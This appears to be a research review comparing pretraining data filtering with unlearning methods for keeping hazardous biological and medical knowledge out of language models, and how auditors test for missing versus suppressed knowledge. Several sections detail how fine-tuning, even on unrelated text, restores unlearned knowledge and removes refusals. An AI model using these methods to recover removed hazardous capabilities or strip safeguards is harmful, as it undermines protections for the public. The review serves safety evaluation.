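In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues tested how text missed by a filter affects a model. They trained models with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. They had made the Spanish stories by translating the English ones, so they knew exactly which text a perfect filter would remove and could choose how much of it to let through.

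The filtered models' predictions of Spanish text improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. One of the simulated filters missed 1% of the Spanish text, or about 7 million tokens.

A model can probably learn a language more easily than a set of facts from the documents a filter misses. Spanish stories share common words and grammar, so training on a few of them helps a model predict the others, but a stray document about Titan teaches it almost nothing about Saturn's other moons. The experiment shows that small filtering errors can matter, but it may exaggerate their effect for a subject made up of separate facts.

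Shilov and colleagues also tried an alternative to filtering that works better when some of the target text is missed. They let text labelled as Spanish change only a small, designated part of the network, and deleted that part after training. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the same part, so the deletion removed much of its effect too. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

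They expect filters to need greater accuracy as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. They also cite a finding that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow, though this may not apply to learning facts. In contrast, Rathi and Radford's medical filters had more effect on larger models. Nobody has settled which trend would hold for a model the size of gpt-oss.

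### A subject that appears in other subjects

Developers can also deliberately keep documents that contain relevant text because those documents are useful for other reasons. Shilov and colleagues studied this with models of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed the articles that a topic classifier labelled as biology. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which were likely to contain much of the remaining biology.

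The table shows how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of article equally well, as a share of the full training run's computation.

| Articles tested | Only biology removed | Related subjects also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and the environment | 93% | 33% |
| General subjects | 110% | 115% |

The stricter filter barely reduced the model's ability to predict biology any further, but it badly damaged its ability to predict the related subjects. By this measure, the model had learned only a little biology from the articles on medicine and chemistry. The general scores rose above 100% because both filtered models spent more of their training on general articles.

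The models were too small to get meaningful results on question-answering tests such as WMDP. A model can also predict part of a biology article just by knowing English, so the remaining 5% may not reflect any knowledge of biology. Shilov and colleagues warn that a much larger model might learn a lot from the few relevant passages that remain.

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 learned basic French from French text left in its training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they deliberately removed non-English web pages, and that a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a French phrase and then translated it, such as an article explaining that "parfum" is the French word for perfume.

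When the researchers showed GPT-2 a few example translations and then a new sentence, it could translate a little, though they had not expected it to translate at all. On a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100, it scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French. The best system trained without example translations scored 33.5 from French into English at the time. GPT-2's French was therefore poor, and it did better when translating into English, where its strong English could help.

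Later work suggests that this is common. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English training collections contain a significant amount of text in other languages. Even when this text makes up less than 1% of a large collection, which is within the error rate of a good language classifier, it can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. Models performed better in a language when their pretraining data contained more of it.

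Whether GPT-2's French counts as a failure of the filter depends on what the filter was for. Keeping an English article about perfume was correct if the aim was to remove French pages, but a mistake if the aim was to produce a model that knew no French.

### Facts worked out from other documents

A model may also answer by inferring a fact that appears in none of its training documents. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that links Titan to Saturn. One remaining document mentions that the Huygens probe landed on Titan, and another mentions that the spacecraft carrying Huygens went into orbit around Saturn. A model could combine the two to work out that Titan orbits Saturn.

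In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models can make this kind of connection during training. They gave Paris an invented label, "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of its distance from other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city. When asked about City 50337, the model could often name the city, its country and a typical food, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

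In another task, the researchers trained models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then report whether the coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both models are old, so current ones may be better at such tasks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) compares these results with a separate finding that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display.

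Recovering a filtered fact would usually be harder than the Paris experiment. That model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, with thousands of statements to learn the connection from. A filter would also remove much of the background knowledge, and the remaining clues might be few and scattered among millions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues found that the ability to infer facts this way was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns, and left open how much it matters in practice.

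A model can also work out an answer by reasoning through several steps. An auditor who removes a reasoning model's refusals may therefore get a correct answer that the model had never stored. Such an answer may be just as serious a misuse concern as a stored fact, but it doesn't show that the filter missed anything.

A developer can search its training data for a statement of the fact. If it finds one, the filter missed relevant text, although the model might still have learned the fact another way. An outsider who has only the model's weights cannot do this search.

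### Answers supplied with the question

Filtering pretraining data doesn't limit what people can show a model after training. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues created a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers on the filtered subjects. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

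The test had two forms. The closed-book form included only the question and the possible answers, and the open-book form added the abstract. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book test.

The open-book result measures reading because the answer is in the passage. A person who has never heard of Titan could read that it "circles Saturn every sixteen days" and then correctly say which planet it orbits. Similarly, a filtered model could get a good open-book score even if it knew nothing about the subject before it saw the passage. Only the closed-book score is evidence of what the model had stored.

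The open-book test may still help an auditor tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method, to filtered models. These models often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering alone, interfered with their ability to use information on the subject, whether they had stored it or were given it in the prompt.

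If a model reads well on most subjects but cannot answer simple questions from a passage on one subject, an edit to the model is a likely explanation. Neither passing nor failing this test shows whether the model has the knowledge without the passage. A model that fails may have been trained on filtered data and then edited, and an ordinary unfiltered model can also pass by reading the passage.

The test is also limited evidence of what someone could do with a filtered model and a set of papers. Finding an answer in one short abstract is much easier than judging which of several papers is reliable or combining them into a plan. A model with gaps in its background knowledge might do much worse on those tasks. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little.

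They suggest this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter sensitive knowledge out of the model, store it in a separate database, and give the model access to the database only when it is helping trusted users.

### Partial recovery in a biological sequence model

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found signs of excluded knowledge in Evo 2, a model trained on genome sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's developers had left a large group of viruses out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues tested the model with BioRiskEval, a set of tests they introduced to measure how well it predicts sequences of the excluded kind and some of their properties.

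In one test, the researchers had the model rank small changes to a sequence by their effect and compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. They also trained linear probes to predict the effects from the models' activations, including those of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model not trained on genetic sequences.

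| Source of the ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2's own predictions | 0.034 |
| Evo 2's own predictions after further training on excluded material | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2, without further training | 0.151 to 0.159 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.10 |

The further training brought Evo 2's performance close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out this material. The probe reached a similar level without changing Evo 2. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 already contained relevant information that did not show up in its predictions. Evo 2 had neither refusals nor an unlearning edit, so a model can give poor answers despite containing usable information, even when nobody has deliberately suppressed that information.

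A probe on Llama, which had no training on such sequences, reached about two-thirds of the score of the probe on Evo 2. Much of the Evo 2 score may therefore come from the measured examples used to train the probe, with a smaller part coming from Evo 2's pretraining. In a test of a second property, the probe on Evo 2 did 77% better than the one on Llama. This is stronger evidence that pretraining contributed, but the test used far fewer examples and only one kind of virus.

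All these scores are also low. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe Evo 2's predictions as too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily. ESM 2 is itself poor at this task, so a model can match it and still perform poorly. It is also a different type of model from Evo 2, so it is not a proper reference model.

Recovery also depended on how closely the new training data resembled the test data. After training on close relatives of a group the researchers had held back, Evo 2 soon predicted that group about as well as ordinary sequences from its original training data. After training on more distant relatives, it improved much less, and in one case hardly at all.

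This pattern suggests why the result may apply only partly to language models. Related organisms have similar sequences, so learning about one group helps a model predict another. Facts in text are often more arbitrary. A model could not learn that Titan orbits Saturn by reading about Jupiter's moons, for example. Wei and colleagues note that filtering has sometimes remained effective in language models, even after further training. Their result is probably a better guide to abilities that depend on widely shared patterns than to a model's recall of specific facts.

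## How fast missing and suppressed knowledge return under fine-tuning

When a model still fails questions after its refusals are gone, further training can help explain why. Suppose an auditor has two models that both say Titan orbits Jupiter, and trains each a little more on recipes for Italian food. One model then answers that Titan orbits Saturn. The recipes can't have taught it that, so it must have encoded the fact already, and the training must have disturbed whatever kept the fact out of its answers. The other model keeps saying Jupiter until the auditor trains it on an article about Titan. The second model probably lacked the fact, although it might instead have had a block that training on recipes didn't disturb.

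What a result shows therefore depends on the text used for the further training.

| Further training on | If correct answers return | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The model already encoded the facts | The facts are absent, or this training did not undo the block |
| Other facts on the subject | The same, if nobody could infer the tested facts from the others | The same |
| The tested facts themselves | Little, because an ignorant model can learn them too | The model has trouble learning, perhaps because of damage |

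In the last case, only the speed of learning is informative. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time as a measure. If a model regains a fact after 50 steps of training, a tester can't tell whether the fact was hidden or gone without knowing how many steps a model that never learned it would need.

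### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

The clearest results come from unlearned models. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) needed very little intervention to recover most of the ability that RMU had hidden. Deeb and Roger then designed a test that separates recovering a fact from teaching it again.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed that fact, the model's weights should be no different from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. In symbols, the condition is:

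I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ and U(θ) are the model's weights before and after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity provides about another. A value of zero means the weights after unlearning contain no information about the answer. The definition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can directly calculate how much information unlearning leaves in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were meant to be independent; for example, the date of one historical event doesn't reveal the date of another. If the model's accuracy on the held-out facts rose, the information must already have been in its weights.

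"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests whether retraining a model on some of the facts it was made to unlearn also brings back the others. The tests used the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. They were run mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three kinds of unlearning: RMU, training that makes the unwanted facts less likely, and training on wrong answers. In every case where the model had learned the facts in pretraining and the unlearning did little damage elsewhere, the unlearned model after retraining reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

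Correcting for lucky guesses lowers that percentage. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, and the unlearned model reached 88% of that score, or 52.8%, it would have recovered 27.8 of the 35 points above chance. That is about 79%, so most of the information would still have survived.

Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the dates.

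The test is valid only if retraining on some facts does not improve a model's guesses about the others. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, took a model that had never been trained on any of them, and retrained it on some. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, not far above chance. They could not run the same check on real events, because any ordinary model has already been trained on text about them. A model pretrained on text filtered to remove a real subject would allow an equivalent check for that subject.

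The invented birthdays were an exception when Deeb and Roger taught them to a model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. Retraining then recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three methods, but most of it for the third, RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. An unlearning method can therefore look much better on facts added by fine-tuning than on the pretraining knowledge it is meant to remove.

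### How often the held-out test misses knowledge

Failure to recover a fact is strong evidence that the model lacks it only if the test rarely misses facts that are present. Deeb and Roger measured how well retraining recovers hidden facts in one difficult case. They built a model known to contain a set of birthdays and trained it to hide them while still answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it had to hide the facts person by person instead of suppressing birthdays in general. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

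They still expect the test to fail against some kinds of hiding. If a model blocked each fact in a different place, unblocking some would not help with the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't easily cover a skill such as programming, where practising one task helps with the next.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of very small networks, reports that recovery after suppression depended on which parts of the network further training could change. A tester who kept the wrong part fixed might see no recovery and mistakenly conclude that the information was gone. The researchers say their results do not establish that language models behave the same way.

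### Why unrelated training undoes an edit

Fine-tuning a model on unrelated material can restore knowledge that unlearning removed. This may be partly because many unlearning edits are shallow and ordinary training tends to reverse them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines this in small models. The researchers erased a concept, fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, and compared the two changes to the weights. The fine-tuning mostly moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken, so it seemed to be undoing the edit. There was little sign that the model was finding a new way to recover the concept.

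In large models, the form of the fine-tuning text may matter more than its topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about those ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test questions.

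Training on questions about different people restored the forgotten names better than training on facts about the right authors. After one unlearning method, training on those facts restored none of the names, while a small amount of training on similarly worded questions restored them.

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark whose results had linked recovery to the topic of the training text. Its sets of text differed in size, so the model had received more training on some than on others. When they gave every set the same amount of training and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, restored forgotten answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did.

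The basic inference still holds after these results, because filler text does not contain the answers. But the results make a failed recovery harder to interpret. An auditor who trains a model on encyclopedia articles and then tests it with multiple-choice questions might see no improvement only because the articles and questions differ in format.

An auditor who fine-tunes a model on harmless examples to remove its refusals may also partly undo an unlearning edit. The model would then answer correctly for two reasons, and the auditor could wrongly attribute all the correct answers to the missing refusals. This mistake wouldn't change the conclusion that the model had the knowledge, but the auditor would misjudge what had been hiding it.

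### Filtered models do not rebound

O'Brien and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the *Deep Ignorance* models. The filtered models and the unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking started with similar scores. The researchers then fine-tuned both on general Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats.

The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. The circuit-broken models rapidly regained their lost performance.

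This is the most useful comparison for telling missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, because both kinds of model had the same architecture, further training and tests. It also addresses much of the concern about the form of the training text. Wikipedia prose looks nothing like the test questions, yet training on it was enough to undo circuit breaking, so ineffective text doesn't explain why the filtered models didn't change. Nobody had edited the filtered models or trained them to refuse, so there was no obvious block for the training to remove.

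O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the filtered subject itself. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers surveyed earlier work on models with at least a billion weights and found no study that had used as many steps or as many different examples.

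Three hundred million tokens is roughly 225 million words, but only about 0.05% of the text that these models processed in training. Someone who has a large collection of relevant papers and can pay for the computing can therefore attempt this kind of relearning at a small fraction of the cost of building a model. Combining on-topic fine-tuning with relevant passages in the prompt also succeeded against every model the researchers tested, including the filtered ones.

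The slow relearning fits the view that the filtered models had a lot to learn. On its own, it would be weaker evidence than the result with Wikipedia text, because many things can make a model learn slowly, but it is hard to explain how unrelated text could restore a fact that was never there.

### Counting the tokens

Several studies have measured how much on-topic text a filtered model needs to catch up with one that was never filtered. Comparison with an unmodified model matters even when the amount of training is very small. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it from producing a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret, which came back after one to three steps, depending on the edit. The unedited model, which already knew the secret, needed two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so the edits had made almost no difference. Without this comparison,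 the result would be hard to interpret, because a model might learn a short string it had never seen in three steps.

In all three studies in the table, researchers measured how well an unfiltered model predicted text on the subject, then counted how many on-topic tokens each other model had to be trained on to do equally well. The last column compares each result with the result for RMU in the same study.

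| Study and model size | Subject | Treatment | Tokens needed | Relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | RMU | Ratios only | 1 |
| | | Document filtering | Ratios only | 1.5 |
| | | Token masking | Ratios only | 3 |
| | | Token removal | Ratios only | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | Biology | RMU | 13 million | 1 |
| | | Biology articles filtered | 85 million | 6.5 |
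| | | Related subjects also filtered | 92 million | 7 |
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion | Medicine | Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.7 |
| | | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1 |
| | | Token removal | 0.23 million | 1.5 |
| | | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 14 |

In the first two studies, every filtered model took longer to catch up than the model treated with RMU. Rathi and Radford also report that the RMU model began with much worse predictions of medical text than the filtered models. It improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning started, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This is what one would expect if RMU had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had to learn it.

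The gap also widened with model size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, and this share fell faster for RMU than for any kind of filtering. If the trend continued, RMU would offer even less protection in a model the size of gpt-oss, but gpt-oss is more than sixty times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model.

The ratio of 1.5 for document filtering is surprisingly low, because the document-filtered model had read almost no medical documents and had scored around chance on medical exams. Taken at face value, the ratio would mean that this model was nearly as close to knowing medicine as one that had read all the medical documents and then undergone RMU. Either it learned medicine remarkably fast, or reaching the target required less medical knowledge than it appears to.

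Shilov and colleagues' method confines a subject to part of the network and then deletes that part. The resulting model took 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, the same as the model with the stricter filter. It was slightly worse in general than the filtered models, so it might have relearned slowly just because it was weaker. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when general performance was equal. In the later stages of fine-tuning, it learned biology at about the same rate as the model with the weaker filter. This suggests that the deletion left about as much to relearn as filtering would have.

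### Why the counts do not share a scale

In the table, document filtering withstands fine-tuning for longer than RMU in two studies and for less time in the third, *DETER*. These results are compatible because the studies applied RMU to different starting models. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, tested RMU as an alternative to filtering. *DETER* applied it to a model whose pretraining data had already been filtered, so its result shows how much RMU adds to filtering. Adding RMU increased the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to recover the knowledge by about half.

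The absolute counts differ even more. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed 85 million tokens, 850 times as many as the 0.10 million needed by the one in *DETER*. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had read about 137 million tokens of biology, which made up 3.7% of its 3.7 billion training tokens. To catch up, the filtered model had to read about 62% as much biology, which is close to learning the subject from the beginning.

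In *DETER*, the unfiltered model had trained on roughly a billion tokens of medical text or more. The filtered model caught up after training on about 100,000 tokens, one ten-thousandth as much. That is about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, and it is hard to believe that the model learned medicine from so little text.

A likely explanation is that the recovery target in *DETER* partly measured style. The researchers pretrained their models on educational web pages, then fine-tuned and tested them on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. Even the unfiltered model had seen little writing of that kind, and the filtered model's loss on it was only 0.21 higher. The filtered model may have closed that gap by learning how research papers are organised and phrased, without learning much medicine. Shilov and colleagues took their test articles from the same encyclopedia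 as their training data, so their model had less to gain from learning the style.

*DETER* also tested whether models that had caught up on PubMed text could answer medical questions. The next table shows how much worse models with 521 million weights were than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers, so zero would mean full recovery.

| Treatment | PubMed tokens needed | Gap on medical questions before | Gap after catching up on text |
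|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

When fine-tuning had made each model as good as the unfiltered model at predicting medical articles, none had recovered its ability to answer medical questions. The document-filtered model answered them slightly worse than it had before fine-tuning.

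The RMU row shows suppression on top of absence. RMU had widened the gap from 1.37 to 5.35, and a small amount of fine-tuning reduced it to 1.63, close to the 1.54 of the model that had only been filtered. The fine-tuning reversed most of RMU's effect but did not supply the knowledge that was already missing. An auditor who saw only the first part of this recovery might have expected it to continue until the model had learned medicine, but the model had no more suppressed knowledge to recover.

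*Deep Ignorance* used yet another measure of recovery, whether models could answer biology questions. Its figure of 300 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million in *DETER*, therefore doesn't show that one filter worked 3,000 times better. The two studies also used different subjects and filters, and their models differed in size by a factor of nearly seven.

Results differ even between studies of the same subject. Rathi and Radford's model trained with token removal resisted fine-tuning almost nine times as long as their document-filtered model. In *DETER*, which copied much of their design, the ratio was only about two. *DETER* used smaller models and different classifiers, removed a different share of the text and trained its models differently. Any of these changes could have contributed to the lower ratio.

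A count of tokens is therefore most informative within a study, where the researchers have held the size, subject and finish line constant.

### When slow relearning comes from suppression

*DETER* raises a deeper problem with using relearning speed as evidence that a model lacks knowledge. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but at intervals during pretraining they trained the model to give the text of some of these documents a lower probability. Pretraining was otherwise ordinary.

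The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the target, about 20 times as many as the model that had only been filtered. This ratio grew with model size, from three at 113 million weights. The model was by far the slowest of the group to relearn, but that doesn't mean it lacked the most knowledge. It can't have missed more medical text than the filtered model did, because the researchers removed the same documents from the ordinary training of both. If anything, it was exposed to more, since part of its training used medical documents.

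The suppressed model's predictions also indicate that it has learned to avoid medical text. Before fine-tuning, its loss on PubMed text was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was only 0.21 above. The filtered model never read medical documents, but it can still rely on grammar and common words. The suppressed model's much larger gap means that it gives very little probability to words that a model without medical knowledge could predict fairly easily.

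The clearest evidence comes from a smaller test without filtering. The researchers trained a model with 113 million weights on all the medical documents in the usual way, with the suppression added. This model also needed more fine-tuning, even though no medical material had been removed from its training data. The researchers suggest that a larger model might keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression, which would make it slow to relearn knowledge it still had.

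How poorly a model performs before fine-tuning is a bad guide to how long relearning takes. The RMU model in *DETER* began 4.05 points above the unfiltered model but needed only 0.15 million tokens to catch up. *DETER* also compared two versions of its own method at the smallest model size. On medical text, one version began 0.47 points above the unfiltered model and the other 10.99 points above, but the two took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to catch up. Nearly all of the extra damage in the second version disappeared within the first few steps.

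### Slower than learning from scratch

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* how suppression can slow relearning while the knowledge remains. They trained small models on an artificial language built from four levels of rules, in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. They then continued training on text that used only half of those ways. The models soon stopped writing with the rules for the other half, but they could still read those rules and use them to predict what came next for much longer.

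The researchers then resumed training on the full language and measured how long one of these models took to start using the deleted rules again. They compared this with the time taken by a model learning the language from scratch.

Early in suppression, the model relearned three of the four levels faster than a new model could learn them, which is the usual sign of suppressed knowledge. Relearning took longer as suppression continued, even while the model still represented the deleted rules clearly. The model had assigned those rules lower and lower probability, and the new training had to reverse the whole drop. After very long suppression, the representations had also decayed, and relearning three of the four levels took longer than learning them from scratch.

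A new model learned the lowest level of rules in very few steps. The suppressed model learned them more slowly at every point, even when it still encoded them. An auditor who used the new model as a baseline would have concluded that the suppressed model knew nothing about these rules.

Luo and colleagues timed how long only one model took to relearn the artificial language, so the exact order of the levels may not be reliable. They found a similar pattern in models trained on English and French and then on English alone. These models quickly stopped writing French. The models recovered French immediately if French text returned soon afterwards, but relearned it much less readily after longer training on English.

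Fast relearning is therefore stronger evidence than slow relearning. Rapid recovery suggests that the knowledge was already there, particularly when a model known to lack it takes much longer to learn it. Slow relearning suggests that the knowledge was absent only if other causes, such as general damage to the model or training against the subject, are unlikely. O'Brien and colleagues could rule out training against the subject for their filtered models because they had trained the models themselves. Someone who downloads a model from a company that does not describe its training can't rule it out.

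Testing with held-out facts may give misleading results less often than measuring speed. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning. After searching more widely for a way to retrain it, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, which showed that the resistance had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

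*DETER* tested further training only on medical text, so it doesn't show whether unrelated text would bring back any medical knowledge. It also leaves open why its models relearn so slowly. They might contain less medical knowledge than the filtered models, or they might organise it differently in relation to their other knowledge. The paper suggests comparing the models' internal representations to find out.

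## Testing for knowledge inside the model

Researchers can also look for an unstated answer in a model's activations and in the probabilities it gives to possible replies.

### Looking for an unstated answer

Suppose a model completes "The moon Titan orbits the planet" with "Jupiter", and an auditor wants to know whether the model encodes the right answer, Saturn.

The auditor could train a linear probe by collecting statements about other moons, some right ("Europa orbits Jupiter") and some wrong ("Europa orbits Mars"), recording the model's activations at the end of each, and training a simple classifier on those activations to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier then rates "Titan orbits Saturn" as more likely to be right than "Titan orbits Jupiter", the activations probably encode the fact, because the classifier never trained on Titan. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe of this kind,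 training a separate classifier on each layer and keeping the layer that works best on a development set.

The *logit lens* shows a model's intermediate predictions without needing a classifier. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which revises the activations from the previous layer. A final step converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's activations. If the auditor's model gives "Saturn" the highest probability at layer 20 and "Jupiter" the highest at layer 30, the layers in between have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

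The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, and warned that it shows only part of what a model contains. In one example, GPT-2 read a text that repeated a phrase about the word "plasma" and correctly predicted the word the second time. The lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers, so the model must have had the information earlier in a form the lens could not read.

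The simplest test is to measure the probability the model gives to "Saturn" when it answers "Jupiter". A probability of 30% might suggest some knowledge of Titan, but the auditor can't be sure without knowing what probability a model that never learned about Titan would give.

A model can contain an answer it doesn't state even if no one suppressed it, as the Evo 2 results showed. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internal state ranks answers more accurately than any score based on its outputs. In three language models, the internal scores revealed 40% more knowledge on average than the output-based scores.

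### Facts about people who do not exist

Researchers had used probes, the logit lens and relearning to judge unlearned models. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) reports that nobody had checked these tests on models where the correct verdict was known, and so built models for doing that.

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of twelve, such as Paris, Cairo or Oslo. Each city is a single token, so every test could check for a single token. Kaleem used fine-tuning to teach two small models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million), the cities of 108 people, and later tried to make the models forget 48 of them. The remaining 48 of the 156 people served as controls, and neither model learned anything about them.

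Each model then had three versions whose knowledge Kaleem could be sure of:

| Version | How Kaleem made it | The 48 birth cities |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Fine-tuned on all 108 people | Learned, and given correctly |
| Absent | Fine-tuned from the same starting point, without the 48 people | Never learned |
| Suppressed | Took the "present" version and applied unlearning to its upper layers only | Still encoded in the lower layers |

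To make the suppressed version, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so they process every question exactly as before. Anything they encoded about a person's birth city must still be there, even if the upper layers no longer turn it into an answer.

Unlearning can also damage a model, and that damage might look like forgetting in a test. Kaleem therefore compared the models at a matched point, which an unlearned model reached once it got at most 15% of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the people it was meant to retain, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

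### Telling hidden facts from missing ones

Kaleem used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each test separates the suppressed model from the never-taught model. Each test gives every forgotten person a score in each model. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the suppressed model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the never-taught model, counting ties as half.

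For example, if the suppressed model's scores are 3, 5 and 9 and the never-taught model's are 1, 2 and 4, the suppressed model has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairings, for an AUROC of 0.89. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the models, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A value near 0 also means good separation, but with the never-taught model scoring higher.

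| Test of suppressed against never-taught | GPT-2 Small | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions worded as in training | 0.55 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Answers to reworded questions | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

The models' answers barely distinguished suppressed facts from missing ones. To see how much AUROC varies by chance, Kaleem trained two more never-taught versions with different random seeds and compared them with the first. On GPT-2, these comparisons gave AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.56, so even the 0.58 for reworded questions is barely above what chance can produce.

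The internal tests did much better. The logit lens had an advantage because Kaleem had frozen many of the layers it examined, so its high scores mostly confirm that it can find these facts in a model that certainly has them. The task was harder for the last-layer probes because unlearning had changed that layer, but they still separated the models well.

The relearning test was less decisive, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80 across the two models. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half, beyond any improvement from training on the never-taught controls. Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts uses the same logic.

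A test of a model's answers can easily miss knowledge the model has. In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, a coding error shifted the positions at which GPT-2 read some of the words. The model that had learned all the cities got only 33% to 38% of them right, and its accuracy rose to 100% once Kaleem fixed the error.

### Why probes and relearning disagreed

Kaleem next applied the tests to two standard unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability than the original model did. The table gives AUROCs against the never-taught version of Qwen3.

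| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe at three-quarters depth | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

Both unlearned models seem to have kept the facts, because they regained the cities of people left out of the fine-tuning faster than the never-taught model learned them. The probes suggested instead that both methods had removed the facts. In the RMU model, they identified the right city 10% of the time, the same as in the never-taught model.

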